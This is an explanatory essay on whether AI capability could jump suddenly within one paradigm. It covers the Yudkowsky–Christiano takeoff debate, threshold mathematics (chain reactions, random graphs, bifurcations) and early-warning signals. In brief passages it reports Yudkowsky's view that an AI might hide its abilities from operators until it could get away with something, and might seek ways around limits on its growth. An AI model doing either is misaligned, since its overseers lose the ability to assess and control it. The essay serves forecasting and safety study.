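# Can steady progress within one paradigm produce a sudden jump in capability without warning? The argument from evolutionary thresholds

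## What does the argument claim, and what would count as a precursor?

The argument from evolutionary thresholds uses human evolution to draw a conclusion about the future of artificial intelligence. The brains of human ancestors grew in small steps over millions of years, and humans can now do things no other animal can. Some AI forecasters conclude that AI systems could likewise improve in small steps for years and then gain new kinds of abilities, without a fundamental change in how engineers build them and perhaps with little warning.

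Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give a short form of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Probably". They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same large parts, and that no extra "engineering" module explains why only humans have been to the Moon. The wiring differs somewhat and humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It reached that size through a series of slight enlargements, yet a very wide gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They take this as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold effect, meaning a large change in an outcome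 caused by a small change in an underlying quantity near a particular value. They give the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it leads to slightly more.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where the threshold lay for humans or where one might lie for AI. The key may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough before the whole worked. The threefold or fourfold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains is not much use for predicting an AI threshold either. By their figures, OpenAI's language models grew in about four years from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is equal to five or six chimpanzee-to-human enlargements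 in a row, yet GPT-4 did not change the world as humans have. At most, the human case shows that a threshold exists for one kind of brain.

The argument is most interesting when it concerns a single paradigm, meaning a line of work that keeps the same basic design or principle and improves it by degrees. It then implies that more of the same could be enough to produce a sudden jump in capability, whereas few people would find it strange that a new invention outperforms an old one. Enlarging a model stays within a paradigm, while replacing its architecture may not. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for both, and say that the decisive step might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of research. *Foom & Doom 1* forecasts a change of the second type. It expects a new kind of AI, much stronger than today's and able to do more with the same computing power, to arrive abruptly when the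 world isn't ready for it.

The dispute has a few regular participants. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has defended the idea of a very rapid transition since at least 2008, and Soares, now MIRI's president, is his co-author. Robin Hanson, an economist, debated Yudkowsky that year and expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*, though he still puts the chance of a fast transition at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that collects histories of technological progress; in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* the project calls the question open but finds no convincing reason to expect a large jump. (AGI, artificial general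 intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.)

### Inputs, design, capability and impact

A good deal of the disagreement about whether progress was smooth comes from people looking at different things. At least four are in play:

| | Human ancestry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | brain size, number of neurons | computing power, data, number of parameters |
| Design | the brain's layout and wiring | architecture and training method |
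| Capability | speaking, planning, making tools | proving theorems, writing programs |
| Impact | territory settled, population | money earned, jobs done |

Capability is what a system can do, as distinct from what went into it. Impact is the system's effect on the world. Any of the four can change smoothly while another jumps.

One of Yudkowsky's examples, from the comments on Christiano's essay that open their 2021 discussion, is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact. Neither figure is a measurement. The comparison is between brain design and impact, so it doesn't show how far an individual chimpanzee falls short of an individual human in ability. AI Impacts raises this doubt when it suggests that humans may owe much of their success to group intelligence, through innovations such as language.

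Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, contained only a small amount of new technique relative to earlier AI yet broke the trend in Go performance, so here the jump is between design and capability. With AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the jump is between capability and practical use. He considers it good enough to start replacing other methods, unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold, but in 2021 he thought that neither had much changed the world outside the laboratory.

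The choice of measure matters even when we consider only capability. The Astral Codex Ten post reports an exchange in which one commenter showed that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Another, Gwern, replied that nobody could have predicted from that score which useful abilities would appear at which point. Both can be right, because test scores can improve smoothly while usefulness jumps.

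### What "sudden" can mean

A sudden jump can mean a jump in level, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity. This is an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level expected from its past trend. AI Impacts measures the jump by the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. For instance, it finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in one long-running rating of chess programs in 2007.

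The method needs a past trend and some judgment about how to extend it. If a measure was zero until the first success, the calculation gives infinitely many years of progress, even when the success is unimportant. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for example, went from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts sets such firsts aside. This affects the human case because many of the feats that people cite, such as spacecraft and nuclear plants, are firsts of this type. AI Impacts argues that an important first should also produce a jump on some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If that is right, counting spacecraft is a poor way to show that humans were a discontinuity. A better measure would be something earlier hominids also had to some degree, like the range of territory they occupied.

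"Sudden" can also mean a bend in the trend, after which progress is faster, whether or not the level also jumps. Forecasters call the passage from weak AI to AI that transforms the world "takeoff", and Christiano defines a slow takeoff by growth rates. He expects a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. At present a doubling takes about 25 years. But world output measures impact, and Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. If he is right, economic statistics would never show the bend.

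Finally, growth can be continuous but very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerous to ski down. The post is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Such growth can surprise people even without a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours. Three hours before the dish is full, seven-eighths of it is still empty, although the growth rate has never changed.

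A development can fit one of these meanings but not another. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one to people living through it. Showing that a curve has no breaks therefore rules out only a jump in level on that measure.

### What "without precursors" can mean

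A precursor is an earlier system or measurable sign that shows part of the later change. Saying that a change came without precursors could mean either that no intermediate systems existed or that they existed but showed little of the effect.

Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile built at the University of Chicago, shows why this matters. Christiano had written that before incredibly powerful AI there will be AI that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." The intermediate system was the same pile in a slightly less advanced state. People had also built and experimented with other nuclear systems, but these had little net power output. He says much the same about the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower.

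Yudkowsky guarantees that there will be precursors in the first sense, meaning that however AI develops, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. To disagree with him, critics who point to such systems would also need to show that they had a fair share of the later capability or impact, and had it early enough for someone to act.

It is also a mistake to assume that an intermediate system with little impact had little capability. Regulators can keep a competent self-driving car off the road, and Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI could hide its abilities from its operators until it was confident of getting away with something. In both cases the precursor exists, but statistics on jobs and output would not show it.

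In the human case the first sense is plainly false. Chimpanzees are living relatives of humans, not their ancestors, and the Astral Codex Ten post counts about seven million years of intermediate steps, including *Homo erectus*, which probably had language and spread across most of the Old World. Comparing only the two living species leaves out these intermediates. It is harder to say how much of the later human effect the extinct intermediates showed.

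Even if there were precursors, people may not have been able to recognise them at the time. The same post describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Once researchers identify the right measure, they can draw a smooth line through the whole history, but this doesn't help anyone who had to decide beforehand.

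### What depends on the answer

The practical question is whether forecasters and governments can expect weaker versions of a dangerous capability to appear first. If they do, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and officials can react to those systems before stronger ones arrive. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the main advantage of a slow takeoff is that people who find problems with their safety methods can adjust them before AI becomes much more powerful. If weaker versions do not appear, or appear only an hour ahead, safety methods have to work without that kind of trial, and governments have to act while the conventional view is still that the danger is decades away. A large jump could also give one developer a decisive advantage over everyone else, which is one reason AI Impacts studies the subject.

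Intermediate systems that show little of the effect are a problem for this kind of planning, because testers could examine one and might well be reassured.

The same uncertainty affects plans that rely on a "warning shot", an AI incident alarming enough to change policy without being a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that on the older view, which it associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such plans were basically pointless because any evidence would arrive too late. The essay considers that assumption weaker now, given what people have since learned about AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares are less categorical in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement, where they say that it is hard to predict whether such events will come and that humanity is not prepared to make full use of them.

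They also say that thresholds matter little to their main conclusion that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across the board), everyone will die. They write that this conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds affect how soon people must respond. The writers compare waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon.

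Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, does not accept that the conclusion stands by itself. The book says humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, or making it want what its makers intended. She replies that this holds only if present systems differ so much from the later one that studying them teaches nothing. Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that experience with weaker AI is useful but does not amount to a second try, because the first failure with a system able to take over the world would be final. In the comments there, Collier gave up the claim that the book needs a classic intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, but maintained that its scenario needs a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She also doubted that there is a single level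 of intelligence at which a system becomes able to take over the world, and expected a wide range in which AIs exceed human experts but still cannot do it alone.

Harms's point about finality holds on either view of progress, but it doesn't settle how likely the one try is to succeed. That depends heavily on whether the weaker systems fail in similar ways to the stronger one. Collier claims only that there is a strong argument that humanity might be fine if progress is gradual, and that the book, which promises certainty, does not answer it.

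## How can smooth change produce a sudden effect?

How much we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones depends partly on the process that leads from one to the other. In several simple processes, an underlying quantity changes smoothly while the outcome changes a great deal, and five of these come up under various names in the debate about AI. Some produce an actual break in the outcome, while others produce a steep or bending curve that people can easily mistake for a break on a rough graph.

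### Self-feeding processes

In a self-feeding process, events cause more events of the same type, as when a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons, or a patient infects other people. The key number is the multiplication factor k, the average number of new events each event causes. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, defines k for reactors as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

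Suppose each event causes k further events on average, with k below 1. A single event then starts a chain with an average total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) events. That total is 10 for k = 0.9, 100 for k = 0.99 and 1,000 for k = 0.999. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 events to the average, while the much smaller increase from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900.

The same thing happens in a reactor with a steady source of stray neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a training handbook, gives an example with a source of 1,000 neutrons per second. The neutron level is 2,500 per second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986, although individual fissions work as before. Each time the gap between k and 1 halves, the level doubles. The department's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) gives a second example, in which a detector's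 count rate rises from 42 to 83 per second as k moves from 0.9901 to 0.9950.

A single chain can be much shorter or longer than the average. If the number of new events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent rare events), about 41% of chains at k = 0.9 end with the event that started them, and a minority of long chains raises the average to 10 events. At exactly k = 1, every chain eventually ends, yet the average total is infinite, as the mathematician Joel Spencer explains in *The Giant Component*. By his formula, about 8% of these chains reach 100 events and 0.8% reach 10,000.

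Above k = 1 a chain can grow without limit, but it may still die out early. The chance y that it never dies out satisfies 1 − y = exp(−ky). Francis Galton posed a version of this problem in 1873, about the survival of surnames in a colony. He and Henry Watson noticed that y = 0 always solves the equation and concluded, wrongly, that every surname must disappear. Above k = 1 the correct answer is a second solution, which is about 2% at k = 1.01 and 18% at k = 1.1. Most chains just above the threshold therefore die out, much like chains just below it, and someone who watched only a handful could easily fail to tell which side of the threshold the process was on.

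The speed of growth doesn't jump at the threshold either. After g generations the average size is k to the power g, so at k = 1.0006 it takes about 1,156 generations to double. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports that in the first reactor k was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when fission products decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. In a nuclear weapon k may be around 2.3, so the number of neutrons more than doubles in every generation.

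Yudkowsky also uses k as a metaphor for AI systems that improve AI systems, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. If every equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power than the last, the gains from reinvestment soon become negligible. In the scenario he defends, the returns are well above 1 and the generations are short, because an AI can rewrite its own software or get more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. The formula can't settle which scenario is right, because it treats k as a constant and the disagreement is largely about whether k would rise or fall as the AI improved. Yudkowsky also points out that a capable AI, unlike uranium bricks held in check by a control rod, might look for ways around whatever limits its growth.

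### Many parts that must all work

A machine that needs every part to work can fail almost every time even when each part is fairly reliable. If each of its n parts works with probability q, and the parts fail independently, the machine works with probability qⁿ.

| Reliability of each part | 20 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

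The whole machine hardly improves in absolute terms during most of the improvement in its parts. As each part's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a 20-part machine goes from working about once in a million attempts to about once in 87. Someone who tested only complete machines would have seen almost nothing but failure and missed the large progress that testing the parts would have shown.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds a theory of production on this multiplication. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker has done one task. Output depends on all the workers' skills multiplied together,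 so small differences in skill make large differences in output. Kremer cites figures that put American output per person, adjusted for prices, at 20 times that of Bangladesh. With 20 tasks, and leaving out capital, workers who were 16% better at every task would produce that ratio. With capital included, an even smaller difference is enough, because firms give more equipment to workers who are less likely to waste it.

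Kremer also finds that more skilled workers use technologies with more tasks. The right-hand column of the table shows why this might make progress look sudden. Hardly anyone would attempt a 100-part machine with parts that work 95% of the time, but the machine becomes practical when they work 99.9% of the time. By then, a 20-part machine has almost no room left to improve, so the next advance may be a kind of product that nobody could sell before.

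The value of improving one part depends on how well the others work. If a machine needs all 20 of its parts, and 19 are 99% reliable but one is 10% reliable, the machine works 8% of the time. Bringing the weak part up to 99% raises this to 82%. If the other 19 parts were 80% reliable, the same repair would raise the figure from 0.14% to 1.4%, which few users would notice. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the possibility that AI is near the first situation, with long-term memory as one candidate for the weak part.

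This calculation holds only if parts fail independently and have no backups. If all 20 parts are 90% reliable but fail on the same days, the machine works 90% of the time. If each part instead has an identical backup that fails independently, each pair is 99% reliable and the machine works 82% of the time, without any better parts. Kremer rules out backups by assumption, since in his model two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Anyone who applies the formula to intelligence has to argue that the components of intelligence can't make up for one another either, which is hard without knowing what they are.

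Even where the formula applies, it has no threshold. A 1% improvement to each of 20 parts raises output by 22%, whether output was high or low to begin with. Output jumps only if each part has a minimum level below which it contributes nothing, in which case output stays at zero until the last part reaches its minimum.

### Connection

Erdős and Rényi's *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (1960) starts with a large number n of separate points, or nodes, and adds links between random pairs one at a time. It describes a "remarkable change" at about n/2 links, where the average number of links per node, c, is 1 because each link has two ends. Spencer reports a typical computer run with a million nodes. The largest cluster contained 168 nodes at 400,000 links (c = 0.8) and 309,433 nodes at 600,000 links (c = 1.2).

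The share S of nodes in the largest cluster follows from a short argument, which *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) sets out. A node is outside the largest cluster only if none of its links leads into it. A link to any particular other node exists with probability c/n, and that other node is in the largest cluster with probability S. The chance of having no link into the cluster is then about (1 − cS/n) to the power n, which approaches exp(−cS) in a very large network. This has to equal 1 − S, so

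S = 1 − exp(−cS).

Up to c = 1, the only solution is S = 0. Above that, the share S is 18% at c = 1.1, 31% at 1.2, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The 31% at 1.2 is close to the result of Spencer's run.

This is also the equation for the survival of a chain, with c in place of k. Exploring a network outwards from one node is a self-feeding process in which each node found leads to c new ones on average. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) uses this to explain why the largest cluster's share equals the chance that a chain survives. Below the threshold, a node's cluster contains 1/(1 − c) nodes on average, a special case of a formula that Newman, Strogatz and Watts derive in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. Unlike the chain, the exploration is limited by the finite size of the network. Once it has found half of the nodes, each further node leads to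 only half as many new ones on average, and the exploration eventually stops, much as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect.

Only one cluster becomes this large, because two would soon merge. If each held 10% of the nodes, every new random link would have a 2% chance of joining them, so they would merge after an average of 50 links, whatever the size of the network.

Erdős and Rényi called the change a double "jump" because the largest cluster's size grows with the logarithm of n when c is below 1, with n to the power 2/3 when c = 1, and as a fixed share of the whole network when c is above 1. But that share rises continuously from zero as c increases past 1. *A simple branching process approach to the phase transition in $G_{n,p}$* (Bollobás and Riordan, 2012) gives a short proof that when c exceeds 1 by a small amount ε, the share is about 2ε, so at c = 1.01 the largest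 cluster has about 2% of the nodes. This growth is still fast by most standards. In another of Spencer's runs, with 100,000 nodes, adding about 1,080 links to roughly 52,000 increased the largest cluster from some 2,500 nodes to some 9,100.

The threshold isn't always at c = 1. Real networks often have a few nodes with very many links. Newman and colleagues show that in networks that are otherwise random, the large cluster exists when nodes have, on average, more second neighbours than direct ones. Someone who knew only the average number of links could misjudge how close such a network was to its threshold.

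### Two stable states

Some systems can settle in more than one state, and a slow outside change can remove the one they are in. The simplest equation for this is dx/dt = r − x², where x describes the system, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and r is the outside condition. The system can rest wherever x² = r, so when r = 1 it can rest at x = 1 or x = −1. The first point is stable, because x falls if slightly above 1 and rises if slightly below. The second is unstable, and if x drops below −1 it keeps falling.

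As r decreases, the two resting points approach each other. They are at 0.5 and −0.5 when r = 0.25, and at 0.1 and −0.1 when r = 0.01. They meet at r = 0. If r drops even slightly below 0, there is no resting point and x falls. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

In this equation x falls forever, but in a real system something normally stops it, and the system settles in a second stable state. The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ has such a state. As r falls, the upper resting point exists until r reaches about −0.385, when x is still about 0.58. Then x drops to the only remaining resting point, at about −1.15. Raising r a little does not reverse the change, since the lower state remains stable until r reaches +0.385. A light switch works in roughly the same way, resisting a gradual increase in pressure until it flips, then staying there when the finger lets go.

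The place where the system comes to rest jumps, but the system itself moves there continuously and may start very slowly. It takes about 31 units of time to pass through the region where the resting points used to be at r = −0.01, and about 314 at r = −0.0001, so r may cross the threshold long before anyone sees much happen. A random shock can also tip the system before r reaches the threshold, because the disturbance needed to carry x from the stable point past the unstable one shrinks as r falls, from more than 2 at r = 1 to just more than 0.2 at r = 0.01. The system also recovers more slowly from smaller shocks as r falls, which can serve as an early-warning signal.

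Networks can also behave like this if the rules for forming them favour separate clusters strongly enough. Spencer describes this in a version of the Potts model from physics. The largest cluster is tiny just below the model's threshold and makes up a fixed share of the network just above it. At the threshold, both outcomes have a positive probability. Clusters of intermediate size almost never occur at any setting.

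The model fits best where the present state depends on the previous one, as in a living cell or a society. How it would apply to a series of increasingly large AI models is less obvious if engineers trained each one from scratch, because a larger model would not start in the state the smaller one had reached.

### Overtaking and entry requirements

A trend can also change because something else takes over the record. Suppose that an old technology improves by 2% a year and a new one, which starts at a thousandth of its performance, improves by 40% a year. The time until they meet is the logarithm of the initial ratio divided by the difference between the two logarithmic growth rates:

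t = ln(1,000) / (ln 1.40 − ln 1.02) ≈ 22 years.

The record improves by 2% a year for those 22 years and by 40% a year afterwards, although neither technology's rate of improvement changes. The new technology has about 4% of the old one's performance ten years before it overtakes it, and 73% one year before.

The record rises continuously, but it may seem to jump if people measure it infrequently. The first full year at the new rate brings as much progress as 17 years at the old one. By AI Impacts' method, annual data could therefore show a large discontinuity where continuous data would show only a change in growth rate.

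The bend is softer if the measure adds up contributions instead of recording the best one. With the same two growth rates, the total grows by about 3.5% in the tenth year before the crossing, by 21% at the crossing, and by more than 38% ten years later. Yudkowsky describes a similar scenario for the world economy, which he attributes roughly to Robin Hanson. The first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they become cheaper they do more of it, and growth gradually speeds up from the pace of a human economy towards a doubling of output every one to twelve months. The change in growth rate would be enormous, but it would build up in statistics people already collect.

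An overtaking can become a true jump when there is an entry requirement, a minimum that a technology must reach on one property before its other properties count on a given measure. For example, an aircraft that couldn't cross the Atlantic didn't count in the record for the fastest crossing, however much faster than a ship it was. Suppose a record has been improving by 2% a year and now stands at 100. A new technology's performance has risen gradually from 50 to 300, but the technology hasn't yet met the entry requirement. When it does, the record goes from 100 to 300 at once, which is about 55 years of progress at the old rate.

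Both properties improved smoothly throughout. Anyone following the new technology could have measured the improvement, but it didn't show in the record.

### Jumps, bends and steep curves

A change of scale, such as plotting the logarithm or reciprocal of a number, stretches some parts of a graph and squeezes others. This can turn a steep curve into a straight line, but it can't close a gap, and a smooth change of scale doesn't remove a corner.

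| Process | What happens to the outcome | After a change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding, k below 1 | Average total rises without limit as k approaches 1 | The reciprocal of the total is a straight line that reaches zero at k = 1 |
| Self-feeding, k above 1 | Chance of unlimited growth bends upward from zero | The bend remains |
| Many necessary parts | Steep rise without a threshold | A straight line if both axes are logarithmic |
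| Connection | Largest cluster's share bends upward from zero | The bend remains |
| Two stable states | Resting state jumps | The jump remains |
| Overtaking | Growth rate of the record changes | Two straight lines with a corner on a logarithmic scale |
| Entry requirement | Record jumps | The jump remains, but plots of the new technology's own properties are smooth |

A true jump in level occurs only when a system has two stable states or when there is a strict minimum, either for being recorded at all or as a pass mark for each part. Nuclear chain reactions and growing networks, which some people cite as threshold effects, have very different outcomes on the two sides of the threshold, but intermediate values of the underlying quantity still produce intermediate outcomes. The range of those values can be very narrow.

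Mathematicians have mistaken a steep rise for a jump. In 2000 Dimitris Achlioptas suggested changing the random network so that each step offers two possible links and a rule selects one. One such rule multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join and picks the link with the smaller product, which makes large clusters less likely to merge. According to Spencer, this delays the appearance of the giant cluster from c = 1 to about 1.77, and in simulations the cluster then seemed to appear with about 60% of the nodes already in it. In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer presented what they called conclusive numerical evidence for a true jump. Under their conjecture, the largest cluster in a network of a million nodes would grow from at most 1,000 nodes to at least 500,000 within 20,000 steps. People called the effect "explosive percolation".

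The change was actually continuous. *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous* (2010) studied a similar rule and found that the cluster's share grows as the distance past the threshold to the power of about 0.0555. In the ordinary random network that power is 1, so coming a million times closer to the threshold makes the share a million times smaller. With a power of 0.0555, the share falls by only a little more than half, so no practical simulation could have found the beginning of the curve. Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, objected that this analysis had assumed continuity, and then proved the result for every rule of this type. A jump would require many medium-sized clusters to build up before merging, and they showed that random links would join such clusters into a giant one too early for a jump to occur.

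The proof makes little practical difference to someone with only a few measurements of a real system. A curve that steep has intermediate cases in principle but no useful ones, and a much gentler curve can look just as sudden if the measurements are far apart. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, by the figures in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Comparing only those two models couldn't show whether a change between them was a jump, a bend or an ordinary steep rise.

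## When does a threshold give warning, and when does it not?

People have sometimes worked out where a threshold was before they reached it. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team did this in 1942 while building Chicago Pile-1, the reactor in Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" example. They knew roughly where the threshold lay well before that last hour.

### How Fermi's team foresaw the critical layer

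*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes a pile of graphite layers, each about four inches thick, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide inside. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplied them even while k was below 1. As the pile grew, a smaller share of its neutrons escaped through the surface, so k rose with each layer. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. They also took frequent readings from a neutron counter in a slot in the pile.

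The foil's activity rises without limit as k approaches 1. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official report on the bomb project, explains that an approach to infinity is hard to observe, so the team also calculated R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius and A is the foil's activity in counts per minute. If k in an infinite pile were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to R² and the ratio would stay constant. In better material, A grows faster than R², so the ratio falls, reaching zero at the size where the pile becomes critical.

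| Layers completed | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | |

According to Fermi, the ratio reaches zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. A straight line through any two ratios in the table gives a rough forecast of the threshold. The line through layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at layer 47 or 48, the line through layers 45 and 51 at layer 54, and the line through layers 51 and 54 at layer 56. The early forecasts are too low, which is the safe direction, and they improve as the pile grows.

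The most cautious estimates from before construction were further off. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the estimated height. The builders knew from theory which number to plot, but they needed measurements to find the threshold.

Fermi's conversion from foil activity to energy implies that the pile was producing only about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, two layers before the threshold. Someone who judged the project by its useful output would have seen practically nothing, even though neutron counts had risen about 300-fold since layer 15.

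### Slower recovery as a warning

Fermi also found that the pile responded more slowly near the threshold. When a neutron-absorbing control strip was 1 cm from its critical position, the relaxation time (roughly, how long the neutron level takes to respond) was about four hours, and it was longer when the strip was closer.

Many other systems slow down near a threshold, which may give warning to people who have no equivalent of R²/A. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) write that such thresholds are extremely difficult to predict. But they also report work from several fields suggesting that the same early-warning signals appear in a wide class of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

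The equation for a system that loses its stable state, dx/dt = r − x², shows why. If a shock moves x a small distance y from its stable resting point, √r, then y changes at the rate −2√r·y − y². Because y is small, the y² term hardly matters, so the system recovers at a rate of 2√r. This rate is 2 when r = 1 and only 0.2 when r = 0.01.

Shocks also accumulate when the system recovers slowly. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives the variance of x, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, as σ²/(4√r), where σ is the strength of the random shocks. Successive measurements also become more alike, meaning that their autocorrelation rises.

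| r | Recovery rate | Variance, relative to r = 1 | Correlation between measurements one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

An observer can estimate the last two columns from a record of x, without knowing r or the equation. But much of the change comes late. When r has fallen three quarters of the way from 1 to the threshold at 0, the recovery rate has only halved.

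The best demonstrations come from experiments in which researchers controlled the approach to the threshold. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews two, one with yeast and one with cyanobacteria. Yeast cells survive better at higher densities, so a population that becomes too sparse can collapse. In the yeast experiment, the population's variance and autocorrelation rose as researchers reduced its density towards that point. The cyanobacteria recovered more slowly from disturbances as they neared their threshold.

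In a larger experiment, researchers gradually added top predators to a whole lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports warning signals more than a year before the transition was complete. The food web was already reorganising by then, however, so the signals may not have come before the change began.

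Results from ordinary monitoring are less consistent. In data from the central Baltic Sea, *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found clear warnings with some indicators and weak or no warnings with others. Another study reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

### Jumps that random shocks cause

Slower recovery can warn of a threshold only if the system is approaching it. If a large random shock pushes a system into its other stable state while r stays constant, recovery does not slow beforehand.

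Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) argue in *Tipping points* that this happened repeatedly during the last ice age. A Greenland ice core records abrupt switches from a cold climate to a warmer one, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen aligned the records of 17 events (a figure caption gives 25) and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window before each one. Neither rose significantly before any switch.

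They also simulated the two explanations. Both indicators rose before the jump when a slow change carried the simulated system towards a threshold, but neither rose when a random shock caused the jump under constant conditions. They argue that both indicators need to rise because slower recovery increases them together. An increase in autocorrelation alone doesn't show that a threshold is near.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen conclude that they can exclude an approaching threshold and that the climate jumps have very limited predictability. This now looks a little too strong, because Peter Ditlevsen's 2026 paper with Susanne Ditlevsen shows that a threshold can be near even when nobody can detect the signals. But this objection doesn't affect the older paper's other evidence, which is that the waiting times between jumps fit the pattern of random events that don't depend on when the last one happened.

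### Approaching thresholds without a usable signal

A system can also cross a real threshold without slowing down first. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Hastings and Wysham (2010), in which three species form a food chain and migrate between six areas. The populations fluctuate chaotically, but all three species survive. If the environment becomes slightly more variable, the top predator dies out and the other two settle into a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skew (lopsidedness) of any population changes as the system approaches this threshold. Hastings said in UC Davis' *Climate 'Tipping Points' May Arrive Without Warning, Says Top Forecaster* that "regime shifts with potentially large consequences can happen without warning."

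In another model from the review, predators hunt a prey species that dies out if its numbers fall too low. As hunting increases towards the level that causes extinction, the prey population's variance falls. An observer who had learned from the yeast experiment to watch for rising variance would take this as a good sign. Both cases are mathematical models, so they show that such thresholds are possible, but not how common they are in nature.

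Even a threshold of the standard type gives no useful warning if the underlying quantity changes too quickly. Suppose r falls by 0.001 per unit of time. When it reaches 0.25, the system recovers about 63% of the way from a small shock in one unit of time. The threshold is still 250 units away, which is enough time to notice that the effects of shocks are lasting longer. If r falls a hundred times faster, only 2.5 units remain. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* lists three circumstances that prevent a warning: rapid change, very large shocks and imprecise observations.

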